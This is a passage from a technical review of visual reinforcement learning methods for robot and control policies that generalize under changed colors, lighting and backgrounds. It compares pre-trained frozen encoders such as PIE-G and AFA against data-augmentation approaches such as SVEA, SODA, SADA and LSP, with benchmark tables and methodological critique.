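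| Task | SVEA, easy | TLDA, easy | PIE-G, easy | SVEA, hard | PIE-G, hard | PIE-G's gain over SVEA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 782 | 671 | 587 | 393 | 401 | 2.0% |
| Walker Stand | 961 | 973 | 957 | 834 | 852 | 2.2% |
| Walker Walk | 819 | 873 | 871 | 377 | 600 | 59.2% |
| Ball in Cup Catch | 871 | 892 | 922 | 403 | 786 | 95.0% |
| Cheetah Run | 249 | 366 | 287 | 105 | 154 | 46.6% |
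| Finger Spin | 808 | 744 | 837 | 335 | 762 | 127% |

Yuan and colleagues report a 55% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard test. This is the mean of the six percentages in the last column, so it gives Cheetah Run, where both scores are low, as much weight as Finger Spin. Adding up the returns before comparing the methods gives a gain of 45%. Two of the six tasks showed practically no gain.

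On the easy videos, PIE-G came first on only two of the six tasks, and on Cartpole it scored 195 points less than SVEA. Its average over all six tasks was 744, about the same as SVEA's 748 and TLDA's 753. On the hard videos, the averages were 593 for PIE-G, 408 for SVEA and 291 for TLDA. The frozen encoder therefore gave a large advantage under a severe shift but no general advantage under a moderate one. This fits the idea that augmentation covers changes resembling the altered training images, while pre-training also helps with changes that resemble them less.

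In another comparison, the paper gives SVEA's hard-video score on Walker Stand as 441, which would raise PIE-G's gain from 2% to 93%. This score is probably a copying error, because both it and its error margin match another entry in the same table.

### Textures, colors and weather

Drawer World tests whether a robot arm can still open or close a drawer when surface textures change. For this benchmark, the PIE-G agents trained with random convolution, an augmentation that passes the image through a random filter.

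| Task and method | Training | Wood | Metal | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, DrQ-v2 | 98% | 32% | 46% | 8% |
| Close drawer, SVEA | 70% | 49% | 69% | 72% |
| Close drawer, PIE-G | 99% | 59% | 95% | 71% |
| Open drawer, DrQ-v2 | 100% | 2% | 53% | 5% |
| Open drawer, SVEA | 75% | 47% | 71% | 37% |
| Open drawer, PIE-G | 97% | 79% | 97% | 85% |

PIE-G's average lead over SVEA is about 24 percentage points, but SVEA had learned the tasks less well in training. In the drawer-closing task, SVEA retained about 90% of its training success across the three textures and PIE-G about 76%. In the drawer-opening task, SVEA retained 69% and PIE-G 90%. PIE-G is the better choice for someone who needs a working robot, but only the drawer-opening task shows that it is also less sensitive to texture.

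Yuan and colleagues left out the blended pictures in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a toy brick, which makes it a cleaner test of the encoder. PIE-G scored 199 in the training scene, 122 with a recolored arm, 96 with a recolored platform and 44 with both. DrQ-v2, the same algorithm with an encoder learned from pixels, scored 204 in the training scene and 29, 1.5 and 0.8 under the same three changes. The two agents did about equally well in training, so the gap under shift can't come from one having learned the task better. TLDA scored only 124 in training but came fairly close to PIE-G with the recolored platform (89) and with both changes (36).

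PIE-G also outperformed its rivals when the researchers deformed the arm or the brick, a shift that goes beyond appearance. In the driving simulator CARLA, its performance did not drop much under four unfamiliar combinations of rain, wet roads and sun position, while SVEA and TLDA did poorly.

### Ablations

In an ablation that varied which layer supplied the features, the choice of layer had a large effect under changed colors. Walker Walk scores were 840, 884, 845 and 306 with features from layers 1 to 4, and Cheetah Run fell from 369 at layer 2 to 111 at layer 4. Scores for the first three layers were similar on both walker tasks, so the practical lesson is to avoid the last layer.

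Yuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to early layers preserving outlines while the last layer encodes abstract categories. Resolution is another possible cause. With 84-pixel images, the feature grid shrinks from 11 × 11 at layer 2 to 3 × 3 at layer 4, which leaves little information about where a leg is. Testing with larger images would help separate the two explanations. Agents using layer 4 also learned more slowly in the clean scene, so part of their low score under shift reflects a weaker policy.

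A comparison on the hard videos supports freezing over fine-tuning:

| Task | Fine-tuned | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 455 | 600 |
| Cheetah Run | 122 | 150 |
| Walker Stand | 771 | 852 |

Feature distortion could explain this, but fine-tuning also made learning much slower in the clean scene. Some of the difference may therefore come from unfinished training rather than lost robustness, and the table doesn't separate the two. The fine-tuned agent still beat SVEA on Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, so pre-training seems to have helped there even without freezing.

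CLIP scored 615 on Walker Walk, about the same as the ImageNet classifier, but 676 on Finger Spin, where the classifier scored 762. MoCo came within 15 points of the classifier on all three tasks, and using larger ResNets also made little difference. An encoder trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos, did worse, scoring 441 on Walker Walk and 515 on Finger Spin. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the first-person viewpoint. But the encoder appears to be R3M, which also has a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the videos.

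DINOv2 and MAE performed very differently in the later bed-finding experiments, which contradicts any suggestion from these results that most good image encoders are interchangeable.

The researchers also compared the encoders directly by taking two images of the walker in the same pose against different backgrounds, normalizing each encoder's feature maps and subtracting one from the other. The average difference was 50.9% smaller for PIE-G than for SVEA. Normalizing removes the effect of the features' scale, but the comparison doesn't measure how sensitive the head is to the differences that remain.

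### Batch normalization as adaptation

PIE-G freezes the encoder's weights but not its batch normalization statistics. Batch normalization replaces each value x in a feature channel with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. A network normally stores averages of μ and σ during training and uses them afterward. PIE-G keeps computing μ and σ from incoming images, even during testing.

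A small example shows how much this can do. Suppose a channel has μ = 2 and σ = 1 in the training scene, so a value of 3 becomes 1 after normalization. Dimmer lighting then halves every value in the channel, and the 3 becomes 1.5. With the stored statistics the output is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. With new statistics, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it is (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1, exactly as before. The same holds for any change from x to cx + b with c > 0, because

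[(cx + b) − (cμ + b)] / (cσ) = (x − μ)/σ.

Recomputing the statistics therefore cancels any shift that only rescales or offsets a channel, regardless of which images the encoder was trained on. A video behind the walker is harder to correct for because it changes some parts of the image but not others. Yuan and colleagues still found that the updated statistics improved performance in their most challenging settings.

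This is a form of test-time adaptation in which the network adjusts to the new scene without rewards or gradients. If the statistics come only from the current image, the encoder is still a fixed function of its input. If they accumulate over many test images, the agent is using data from the new conditions, so the test is no longer strictly zero-shot. The paper calls the statistics "ever-updating", which suggests accumulation, but describes all its tests as zero-shot.

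A comparison with an older method shows how much such details matter. Shah and Kumar's *RRL* (2021) used expert demonstrations, readings from the robot's joints, and features from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-34. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt RRL on DrQ-v2 and tested it on the hard videos.

| Task | DrQ-v2, from pixels | RRL, rebuilt on DrQ-v2 | PIE-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 34 | 46 | 600 |
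| Cheetah Run | 23 | 29 | 154 |
| Walker Stand | 151 | 154 | 856 |

RRL also uses a pre-trained ResNet, but it did hardly better than training from pixels with simple augmentation, so pre-training on ImageNet was not enough by itself. Yuan and colleagues attribute PIE-G's better results to its choice of layer and its updated statistics, though the blended training pictures may also have contributed. The brick-reaching results show that PIE-G can withstand color changes without those pictures, but they don't separate the effect of the pre-trained weights from that of the updated statistics.

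A frozen encoder with random weights, used with the same augmentation and updated statistics, would have helped to separate the effect of pre-training from the effects of the other two. The PIE-G researchers did train agents on a random frozen encoder, but only to compare how quickly they learned in clean scenes. Sax and colleagues had included such a control in their tests in unfamiliar buildings. Without it, PIE-G's results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but weaker evidence that pre-training produced them.

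### The re-test on RL-ViGen

Another weakness of PIE-G's comparison with SVEA was that SVEA uses a different base algorithm. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) put eight methods into one code base and trained each with five random seeds on a wider range of tasks. The results were less favorable to PIE-G than those in the original paper, though this was not an independent re-test because both papers have the same first author, Zhecheng Yuan.

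The comparison included two newer methods, SRM and SGQN. SRM randomly removes some spatial frequencies from the training images, which takes out some of the fine detail or broad patterns. SGQN finds the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate and trains the agent to rely on them.

| Task | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor navigation | Colors and lighting | PIE-G best |
| Robot hand | Colors, moving videos and lights | PIE-G best, especially in the hard versions |
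| Robot arms | Colors and lighting | PIE-G slightly ahead of SGQN and SRM |
| Legged robots | Colors and lighting | Methods built for generalization similar; SVEA ahead in the easier version |
| Driving | Rain, wet roads and darkness | SRM best |
| Robot hand | Camera moved slightly | PIE-G and SGQN best |
| Robot hand | Camera moved far | Only SGQN still generalized |
| Driving | Tunnels, narrow roads and roundabouts | All methods poor |
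| Robot arms | A different model of arm | All methods poor |

PIE-G thus continued to perform well under changed colors and lighting in several tasks, including realistic indoor scenes. The driving result qualifies its earlier success in CARLA, where the tests had not included SRM or night conditions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs contain mostly fine detail, so an encoder trained on them performs worse in dark scenes, where little detail is left. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is consistent with how batch normalization works, since updated statistics can correct a uniformly dimmer image but can't restore detail lost in darkness and noise.

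DrQ, a simpler method that trains from pixels, also kept some of its performance in the unfamiliar driving conditions. RL-ViGen suggests that DrQ's policy may have collapsed into producing much the same distribution of actions for every image. If so, it is a real example of a policy that looks robust because its actions barely depend on the camera images.

The re-test also measured training speed on Walker Walk, where DrQ-v2 was the fastest. PIE-G's ResNet added computation at every step. Since PIE-G and SRM did well under different conditions, Yuan and colleagues suggest combining a pre-trained encoder with frequency-based augmentation, but they did not test this.

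## The case for training from pixels with data augmentation

Researchers who favor training from pixels argue that a policy becomes robust to whatever variation it is trained on. Data augmentation adds that variation by altering images the agent has already collected, so it requires no new data. These researchers also consider a general-purpose encoder a poor match for the task, because it has learned from photographs or videos of people, while the policy's input may show only a simulated walker on a checkered floor. A small encoder trained on the task's own images can use all its capacity to represent the joints and objects that matter.

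*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) states that for augmentation to be safe, an alteration τ must leave the value of every action unchanged, so that Q(s, a) = Q(τ(s), a). If the alterations also include the way the test scene looks, the policy has in effect already trained on that appearance. Recoloring breaks the condition when the task depends on color, as when a robot has to push a cube onto a red mark. Even safe alterations make the task harder to learn because they widen the range of images, so the agent needs more experience (*DeGuV*, 2025).

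### Shift, jitter and overlay

Random shift pads an image at its edges, then crops it back to its original size at a random position. With 84 × 84 images and four pixels of padding, the scene moves by at most four pixels horizontally and vertically. Color jitter randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Random overlay, which PIE-G also uses, blends the image with unrelated pictures. When an agent receives several frames at once, they all get the same alteration, because a color change between frames could look like movement.

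Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced random overlay and DMC-GB, the benchmark on which PIE-G later did well. Random overlay mixes each image in equal parts with a photograph from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes. They also distinguish weak augmentations such as random shift, which speed up learning but add little robustness, from strong ones such as overlay and random convolution, which add robustness but slow learning down.

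Weak augmentation is still standard practice. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a laboratory instrument for studying crystals, found that random shifts clearly improved learning with both model-free algorithms it compared.

### Keeping value learning stable

Strong augmentation can ruin model-free reinforcement learning, because the critic learns from targets that contain its own estimates. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward, γ = 0.99, and the critic values the next image at 10 but altered copies of it at 8 or 12, depending on their colors. The target for the same action is then either 7.92 or 11.88 when computed from those copies, and the critic passes this noise on to its estimates for earlier states. Strong augmentation can also produce images that the critic can't fit well, and their errors then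 dominate the gradient and worsen the estimates for clean images too.

SODA, the method of Hansen and Wang, avoids both problems by keeping strong augmentation out of reinforcement learning altogether. The actor and critic see only lightly cropped images. In a separate training step, the encoder f processes a strongly altered image o′, and two small networks, g and h, turn the result into a prediction of the features of the clean image o. The loss is

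‖u − v‖², where u = h(g(f(o′))) and v = ḡ(f̄(o)), each scaled to length 1.

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, as in DINO. The loss equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and v, so it is zero when they point the same way. An encoder that gave every image the same features would also minimize the loss, but it would be useless to the actor and critic, which share the encoder.

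SVEA, the 2021 method of Hansen and colleagues, does use altered images to train the critic, but computes the target from the clean next image. Its loss is the average over the agent's stored experience of

α [Q(f(oₜ), aₜ) − y]² + β [Q(f(oₜ′), aₜ) − y]², where y = rₜ + γ maxₐ Q̄(f̄(oₜ₊₁), a).

Both weights are normally ½. In the example above, the target is now 9.9 every time, and the critic is trained to predict it from both the clean and the altered image. For continuous actions, the target uses the actor's chosen action instead of the maximum over actions. The actor trains only on clean images and should gain robustness from the encoder it shares with the critic.

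Averaged over five DMC-GB tasks, the test returns were as follows, with a maximum of 1,000. The videos are those of the easy test.

| Method | Strong augmentation | Random colors | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | None (random shift only) | 603 | 578 |
| SODA | Random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | Random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA | Random overlay | 889 | 848 |

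On the videos, the choice of augmentation mattered more than the choice between SODA and SVEA. Switching from convolution to overlay raised SODA's score by 227 points, while SVEA scored 38 points higher than SODA when both used overlay. Hansen and Wang also applied the augmentations directly to soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free algorithm underlying both methods. SAC averaged 743 with overlay, not far behind SODA, but only 277 with convolution, compared with 521 with random cropping alone. The safeguards are therefore essential for some augmentations, such as convolution, and only moderately useful for others, such as overlay.

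SVEA also helped a simulated robot arm in tests on 25 scenes with new colors, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. When the arm had to push a cube to a mark, DrQ's success rate fell from 76% in training to 26% in the test, and SVEA's fell from 72% to 48%. DrQ with unprotected convolution never learned the task properly, succeeding 13% of the time in training and 12% in the test. Its retention was still the highest of the three at 92%, which is another case of a weak policy scoring well on that measure.

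### A shallow network against frozen encoders

Comparisons that favored frozen encoders had often left augmentation out of the pixel-trained baseline. Hansen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control*, put it back. They used 17 tasks and three learners:

- behavior cloning for two tasks with a simulated robot hand, five from the DeepMind Control Suite and two on a real robot arm
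- PPO for eight simulated manipulation tasks from PixMC, the benchmark introduced with MVP
- DrQ-v2 for the same five DeepMind Control tasks

The frozen encoders were MVP, R3M and the multi-layer MoCo encoder of Parisi and colleagues, which the paper calls PVR. MVP was trained on 700,000 images of people handling objects, and R3M on 3,500 hours of first-person video. The researchers compared these encoders with a convolutional network of four to six layers, trained only on task data. They kept the settings of the earlier papers, so the frozen encoders were tested under the conditions their developers had chosen.

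The behavior cloning results below are success rates for the hand and the real robot, and returns out of 1,000 for the other tasks. The last column shows the best result from the three frozen encoders on each task, a choice that favors pre-training.

| Task | From pixels | From pixels, random shift | Best frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand: turn a pen | 22% | 75% | 81% |
| Hand: move a ball | 17% | 51% | 48% |
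| Finger Spin | 648 | 661 | 699 |
| Reacher Easy | 261 | 657 | 615 |
| Cheetah Run | 470 | 449 | 558 |
| Walker Stand | 699 | 876 | 818 |
| Walker Walk | 699 | 792 | 788 |
| Real robot: reach | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Real robot: pick up | 25% | 55% | 35% |

The shallow network scored below the best frozen encoder on all nine tasks without augmentation, but above it on five with random shift. Shifting images by a few pixels removed most of the advantage of pre-training, although several margins are small and the robot scores come from only 20 trials per task with each method, repeated for two random seeds.

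With PPO, the shallow network also roughly matched the frozen encoders on most tasks, even without random shift, and no frozen encoder was best on every task. The original MVP comparison had used a small vision transformer as its pixel-trained baseline, and replacing it with a convolutional network was enough to get this result.

On the DeepMind Control tasks, frozen encoders did marginally better than the shallow network with 10 demonstrations per task, but the shallow network generally did better with 100. All the policies got much worse with fewer demonstrations, which Hansen and colleagues take as a sign that learning a policy was a bigger obstacle than learning visual features.

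The clearest benefit of freezing was faster training. For behavior cloning with the robot hand, one update took 0.003 seconds with the fastest frozen encoder and 0.263 seconds from pixels, because each image's features can be computed once and stored. Random augmentation would remove much of this speedup, since it produces new images on every pass. The larger encoders were also slower to run. An episode on the DeepMind Control tasks took 11 seconds with the fastest of them and 3.8 seconds with the shallow network. In reinforcement learning, freezing cut PPO's time per iteration from 19.4 to 11.9 seconds but made DrQ-v2 slower.

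### Robustness of the cloned policies

Hansen and colleagues then tested the DeepMind Control policies on DMC-GB's random colors and easy video backgrounds. These are the normalized returns for behavior cloning, averaged over four tasks:

| Policy | Random colors | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| From pixels, random shift and color jitter | 53.1 | 33.0 |
| From pixels, random shift and overlay | 39.3 | 46.6 |
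| Best frozen encoder | 37.2 | 9.2 |

Weak policies don't explain the frozen encoders' low scores, because on the same four tasks in the training scene the best frozen encoders averaged 716 out of 1,000, slightly more than the 694 of the shallow network with random shift. Each augmentation did best on the test it resembled more closely, but the less suitable one still at least matched the best frozen encoder.

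MVP and R3M were no more robust than a shallow network trained with only random shift. PVR, the only one of the three pre-trained with color jitter, did better. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to the jitter, which is plausible, but the encoders also differ in architecture, data and objective. Parisi and colleagues found that recoloring alone produced worse control in most domains, which suggests a tradeoff between control and any robustness gained this way.

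Adding jitter during policy learning did little for frozen encoders. In the return bound, jitter can make the head less sensitive (a smaller L), but it can't reduce the distance d that the features move, because the encoder isn't trained on the jittered images. Training from pixels with the same jitter can reduce both. The paper's conclusion recommends strong augmentation in both pre-training and policy learning to make these encoders more robust, but its experiment supports this only for pre-training.

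### Fine-tuning and the real-to-sim gap

The same study also fine-tuned the encoders by behavior cloning on the two robot-hand tasks. Average success rates were:

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| MVP | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| R3M | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| Shallow network from pixels | n/a | 19.4% | 63.1% |

The last row shows training from scratch rather than fine-tuning. Without random shift, fine-tuning lowered the scores of all three pre-trained encoders. With it, R3M gained 16.5 points and beat the shallow network by 17, but MVP still did worse than when frozen. Hansen and colleagues attribute MVP's result to the difficulty of optimizing vision transformers. The comparison doesn't include a frozen encoder with random shift, so some of the gain could come from the augmentation alone. The scores also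 measure success in the training scene, so they don't show that fine-tuning made the policies more robust.

Hansen and colleagues explain the improvement by a "real-to-sim gap". The encoders had learned from real-world images, and the tasks were mostly simulated, so the features needed adjusting. But the frozen encoders also showed no clear advantage on the real robot, and Parisi and colleagues got no clear benefit from pre-training on simulator images instead of ImageNet, which suggests that the gap is not the whole explanation. Fine-tuning also adapts an encoder to the task itself, so it would probably help even if the images matched perfectly.

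### How PIE-G's result can also hold

PIE-G used a frozen encoder on the same benchmark and matched or beat SVEA. Zhecheng Yuan and Huazhe Xu worked on both PIE-G and the study by Hansen and colleagues. The two studies used frozen encoders in different ways, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

| Difference | PIE-G | Hansen and colleagues | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
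| Encoder | ResNet-18, ImageNet classifier | PVR, MVP, R3M | In PIE-G, MoCo and larger ResNets did about as well; an encoder trained on first-person video did worse |
| Features | Layer 2 | Standard outputs; PVR combines early and late layers | In PIE-G, layer 4 did far worse |
| Batch normalization | Keeps updating its statistics | Encoders as published | In PIE-G, updating helped in the hardest settings |
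| Learner | DrQ-v2 | Behavior cloning and DrQ-v2 | Hansen and colleagues drew the same conclusion for both |
| Strong augmentation for the head | Overlay | Color jitter, in a separate test | Jitter did little; neither study isolated the effect of overlay |
| Hardest test | Busy videos without a visible floor | Easy videos | No direct comparison |

The pre-training method is unlikely to explain much, since PVR is a MoCo encoder and MoCo worked well in PIE-G. How the policy uses the encoder seems to matter more. RRL, which doesn't use PIE-G's choice of layer or update the BatchNorm statistics, did hardly better than training from pixels with random shift in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Hansen and colleagues found the same for MVP and R3M.

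The results also depend on the severity of the test. PIE-G's large gains came on the hard videos, which Hansen and colleagues left out. It had no comparable lead on the easy videos, or on random colors, where it averaged 785 to SVEA's 755. PIE-G also does not use an ordinary frozen encoder, so the two studies differ mainly on how badly an ordinary one performs under moderate shifts.

PIE-G also uses augmentation, since its head trained on overlaid images on DMC-GB, although *VIGOR* (2026) describes it as "bypassing the need for augmentation-based robustness". Neither study ran the direct test, which would add PIE-G's layer, statistics and overlay to the behavior cloning comparison one at a time.

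### Unforeseen changes and simple scenes

Critics of the pixel-based approach reply that augmentation protects only against changes someone has thought of. The trade-off between jitter and overlay supports them, and so does a weakness of SVEA. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found that SVEA copes with changes of color and light but largely fails when the image rotates or shifts substantially. The standard benchmark, DMC-GB, has no tests for rotation or shifts, so they added some.

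SVEA fails here because its actor never sees altered images. A convolutional network can learn to give a red and a blue floor the same features, but when the image rotates, its grid of features changes as well. The critic has practiced on those features and the actor hasn't. The proposed remedy, SADA, lets the actor choose an action from the altered image and has the critic judge that action from the clean one. The actor's loss for an altered image is

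−Q(f(o), π(f(o′))).

SADA trains on clean images in the same way. It greatly improved robustness to rotations and shifts without adding any parameters, but its designers had to anticipate rotations and include them in the training images.

Augmentation also helps somewhat with changes it does not imitate. Overlaid photographs look little like a recolored floor, yet they raised SODA's average score on random colors to 826, compared with 568 for random cropping alone. Combining augmentations can widen the range of changes a policy handles. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that several strong augmentations together worked better than one.

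The other common reply, which Hansen and colleagues make themselves, is that the benchmarks require little visual knowledge. Most visual control benchmarks began as tasks in which the agent received exact positions and speeds, and designers added cameras later. When the scene is a single body on a plain floor, a small network can learn what it needs from scratch. Hansen and colleagues expect pre-trained encoders to do better on tasks with realistic, varied scenes and many different goals.

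This is a conjecture, but later evidence is consistent with it. In furnished simulated houses, Srivastava and colleagues found that a frozen DINOv2 encoder made PPO more robust, while augmentation brought no reliable gain after 300,000 steps. DMC-GB remains in use, however. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses it to compare its method with DrQ, SODA, SVEA and PIE-G.

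### Noise in feature space

Latent Space Perturbation (LSP), a more recent approach by Zelezetsky and colleagues, adds noise to the features along the directions in which they varied most during training, so it doesn't require guessing which pixels will change. When the background changed in their platform game, the ten most variable directions accounted for 87.5% of the squared shift in the average features.

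LSP finds these directions by principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions in feature space by how much the data vary along them. It repeats the analysis at regular intervals, because the encoder is still learning. If vᵢ is the i-th direction and λᵢ the variance along it, the policy head receives

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ √λᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

instead of the features z. Each εᵢ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. With p = 0.9, a direction with variance 9 receives noise with a standard deviation of 2.7, and one with variance 0.01 receives 0.09. Equal noise in every direction would swamp the second direction while hardly disturbing the first. In the experiments, such uniform noise made the policy worse than no noise at all.

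LSP increased the peak return under changed visuals in the platform game by up to 20%. The paper's results list PPO as the baseline algorithm, but its settings list SAC. On a simulated door-opening task from RL-ViGen, SAC reached an average reward of about 20 with LSP and 13 without it. On five video games from Procgen, a benchmark with computer-generated levels, PPO with LSP beat plain PPO on all five and RAD, which augments the training images, on four. The Procgen results are weaker evidence about appearance shift because new levels also change the layout, and the researchers chose the strength and timing of the noise separately for each game. LSP made training about 9% slower and increased memory use by 11.5%.

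LSP also has a limitation, because it prepares the policy only for feature movement along familiar directions. Inverting all the colors, or changing the background, distractors and agent at once, moved the features in new directions, and LSP's advantage shrank. Similarly, a frozen DINOv2 encoder's features increasingly left the ten main directions as video backgrounds became more severe. The features of a convolutional network trained on the task stayed closer to those directions, which favors training on the task's own images. However, the DINOv2 experiment measured only how the features moved and didn't train a policy on them with LSP, so it is unknown whether feature noise would help a frozen encoder where color jitter did not.

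## The case for adapting the encoder or learning how to read it

A designer who freezes an encoder still has to choose which of its features the policy receives. The usual choice is one summary vector for the whole image, either a vision transformer's [CLS] token or the average of a ResNet's final feature map. An object that fills two of 196 patches contributes about 1% of a plain average, while the table behind it may contribute half. Supporters of the third view think that pre-trained features already contain the information needed for control, but that the summary vector hides it or mixes it with the background. They would train a better way to read the features, or adjust the encoder slightly to suit the task.

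In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for learning how to read the features. They used behavior cloning to train policies on 14 frozen encoders, seven ResNets and seven vision transformers. The policies learned ten simulated robot-arm manipulation tasks from Meta-World, with 25 demonstrations per task. A four-layer policy head received the image features and readings of the robot's own position. The researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds and identified two separate problems, one with time and one with background.

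### Temporal entanglement

When a robot arm picks up a block, it descends, stops, closes its fingers and rises again. The images from the descent and the ascent differ only in the few pixels that show whether the block has left the table, so their features are nearly identical even though the correct actions are opposite. Tsagkas and colleagues call this temporal entanglement.

Suppose the features are the same at two moments, but the expert's vertical action is −1 at the first and +1 at the second. A cloned policy that outputs a in both cases has a total squared error of (a + 1)² + (a − 1)² = 2a² + 2. This is smallest at a = 0, so the policy learns to hover instead of moving as the expert does.

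The proposed remedy adds the step number t to the policy's input in the form of sines and cosines,

sin(2ᵏπt/sᵏ) and cos(2ᵏπt/sᵏ) for k = 0, 1, 2, …,

with s = 100 and 64 numbers in total. The pair for k = 1 completes a cycle every 100 steps. If the arm descends at step 40 and rises at step 60, the sine is 0.59 at the first and −0.59 at the second, so the head can tell the two moments apart. The pair for k = 2 takes 5,000 steps per cycle and works as a slow clock.

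Average success across the 14 encoders was 56% without information about time and 63% with this encoding. FLARE, an older method that supplies the features of recent frames and the differences between them, reached 58%. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that the differences are often close to zero because the features change so little from one frame to the next. Adding the encoding to a policy that already processed 12 past steps with a transformer raised its average success on four tasks from 68% to 86%.

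These gains were all measured in the training scenes. Changing a scene's colors doesn't affect a step counter, but the counter tracks progress only if the task proceeds at roughly the demonstrated pace. If a change of lighting makes the robot miss its first grasp, the counter still advances to the lifting stage. The encoding would probably help a reinforcement learning agent less, since the agent's pace changes as it learns.

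### Attentive feature aggregation

To address the background problem, Tsagkas and colleagues replace the summary vector with a weighted combination of local features and learn the weights together with the policy. They call the module attentive feature aggregation (AFA). The frozen encoder outputs a matrix F with one row of features for each local part of the image, such as a patch in a vision transformer. A trainable matrix, W_K, converts each row into a "key", which determines how much attention the patch receives. A second trainable matrix, W_V, converts each row into a "value", the information the patch contributes to the combination.

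The module also has a trainable vector q, the "query", which is the same for every image once training ends. Its dot product with a patch's key gives that patch's score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

AFA(q, F) = softmax( q(FW_K)ᵀ / √dₖ ) FW_V,

where dₖ is the length of a key. Several copies of this calculation, called heads, run in parallel on different groups of 64 features, so the module can also ignore some kinds of feature.

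Take an image with three patches, which show the gripper, a cube and the table. Let dₖ = 4 and q = (3, 0, 0, 0).

| Patch | Key | Score, q·key/2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.488 | 1 |
| Cube | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.488 | 2 |
| Table | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.024 | 4 |

The output is 0.488 × 1 + 0.488 × 2 + 0.024 × 4 ≈ 1.56. If a new tablecloth raises the table's value from 4 to 10, the output rises by only 0.15, whereas a plain average of the three values would rise by 2.

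The protection depends on the table's key as well as its value. If the new tablecloth's pattern raises the table's score from 0 to 4, the table's weight rises to 0.58 and the output to about 6.4, a larger change than plain averaging would produce. AFA therefore needs an encoder that gives unfamiliar backgrounds different keys from the gripper and the cube. The attention layers in a vision transformer also mix information between patches, so a new tablecloth can slightly alter the gripper's features before AFA receives them.

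### Results under changed lighting, textures and clutter

The test scenes used 30 table textures and random changes to the brightness, color, position and direction of the lights. In the training scenes, AFA raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4%. Under shift, it tripled the success rate for some encoders, including VC-1 and MAE. It improved robustness on every task, but only slightly for opening a drawer.

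In a follow-up paper, *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues compared AFA with two older ways of condensing local features. Spatial softmax, which reduces each feature channel to the average image position where it is active, did slightly better than AFA in the training scenes, but under shift it did worse than the plain summary vector for all but three encoders. TokenLearner, which computes a map of weights from the image, did poorly in both settings.

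Tsagkas and colleagues argue that TokenLearner is weak under shift because its weights depend on the current image, whereas AFA uses a fixed query. This explanation is incomplete, because AFA's weights also depend on the image through the keys. It may matter more that AFA, unlike TokenLearner, makes patches share a fixed total weight and lets each head weight them differently.

AFA helped encoders trained to fill in masked patches the most. With CLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify images, no pooling method, including AFA, beat the summary vector. This is probably because both encoders learn from labels or captions for whole images, which give individual patches little direct training.

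The same group also trained policies on two real robots. One picked up a small box and put it in a can, using DINOv3 features and 60 demonstrations. The other pushed a cube into a marked outline, using features from the original DINO and 20 demonstrations.

| Task and features | Training conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Box into can, summary vector | 87.5% | 17.5% |
| Box into can, AFA | 85.0% | 75.0% |
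| Pushing, summary vector | 4 of 5 | 0 of 8 |
| Pushing, AFA | 4 of 5 | 8 of 8 |

Within each task, the policies did about equally well before the change. In the box task, AFA retained 88% of its score and the summary vector retained 20%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, and a successful grasp alone earned half a point. The changes in this task were up to seven stray household objects, which add clutter as well as altering the scene's appearance. The pushing tests included three lighting changes, and AFA succeeded in all three, but eight attempts are too few to give a precise success rate.

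Measurements of attention are consistent with the intended mechanism. Among the vision transformers, success under shift rose with the share of attention on the robot and the objects it handled (correlation 0.81) and fell as attention spread more evenly over the image (−0.87). Together with the robot results, these correlations make it plausible that focused attention causes robustness, but they don't prove it.

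### Adapters and small updates

The other option is to change the encoder itself, but only slightly. An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into a frozen network. In a common form, it turns a layer's output h into

h + W₂σ(W₁h),

where W₁ compresses h to fewer numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function and W₂ expands the result to its original size. If W₂ starts at zero, training begins with exactly the pre-trained features. With 768 features per patch compressed to 64, an adapter has about 98,000 weights, compared with roughly 7 million in a standard transformer layer of that width.

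An adapter has few weights, which limits the kinds of change it can make but not their size, so it can still amplify a feature that encodes wall color. Tsagkas and colleagues cite earlier work in which adapters improved generalization when the training data included varied objects. The variety matters because an adapter trained in a single room gets no training signal about which differences between rooms to ignore.

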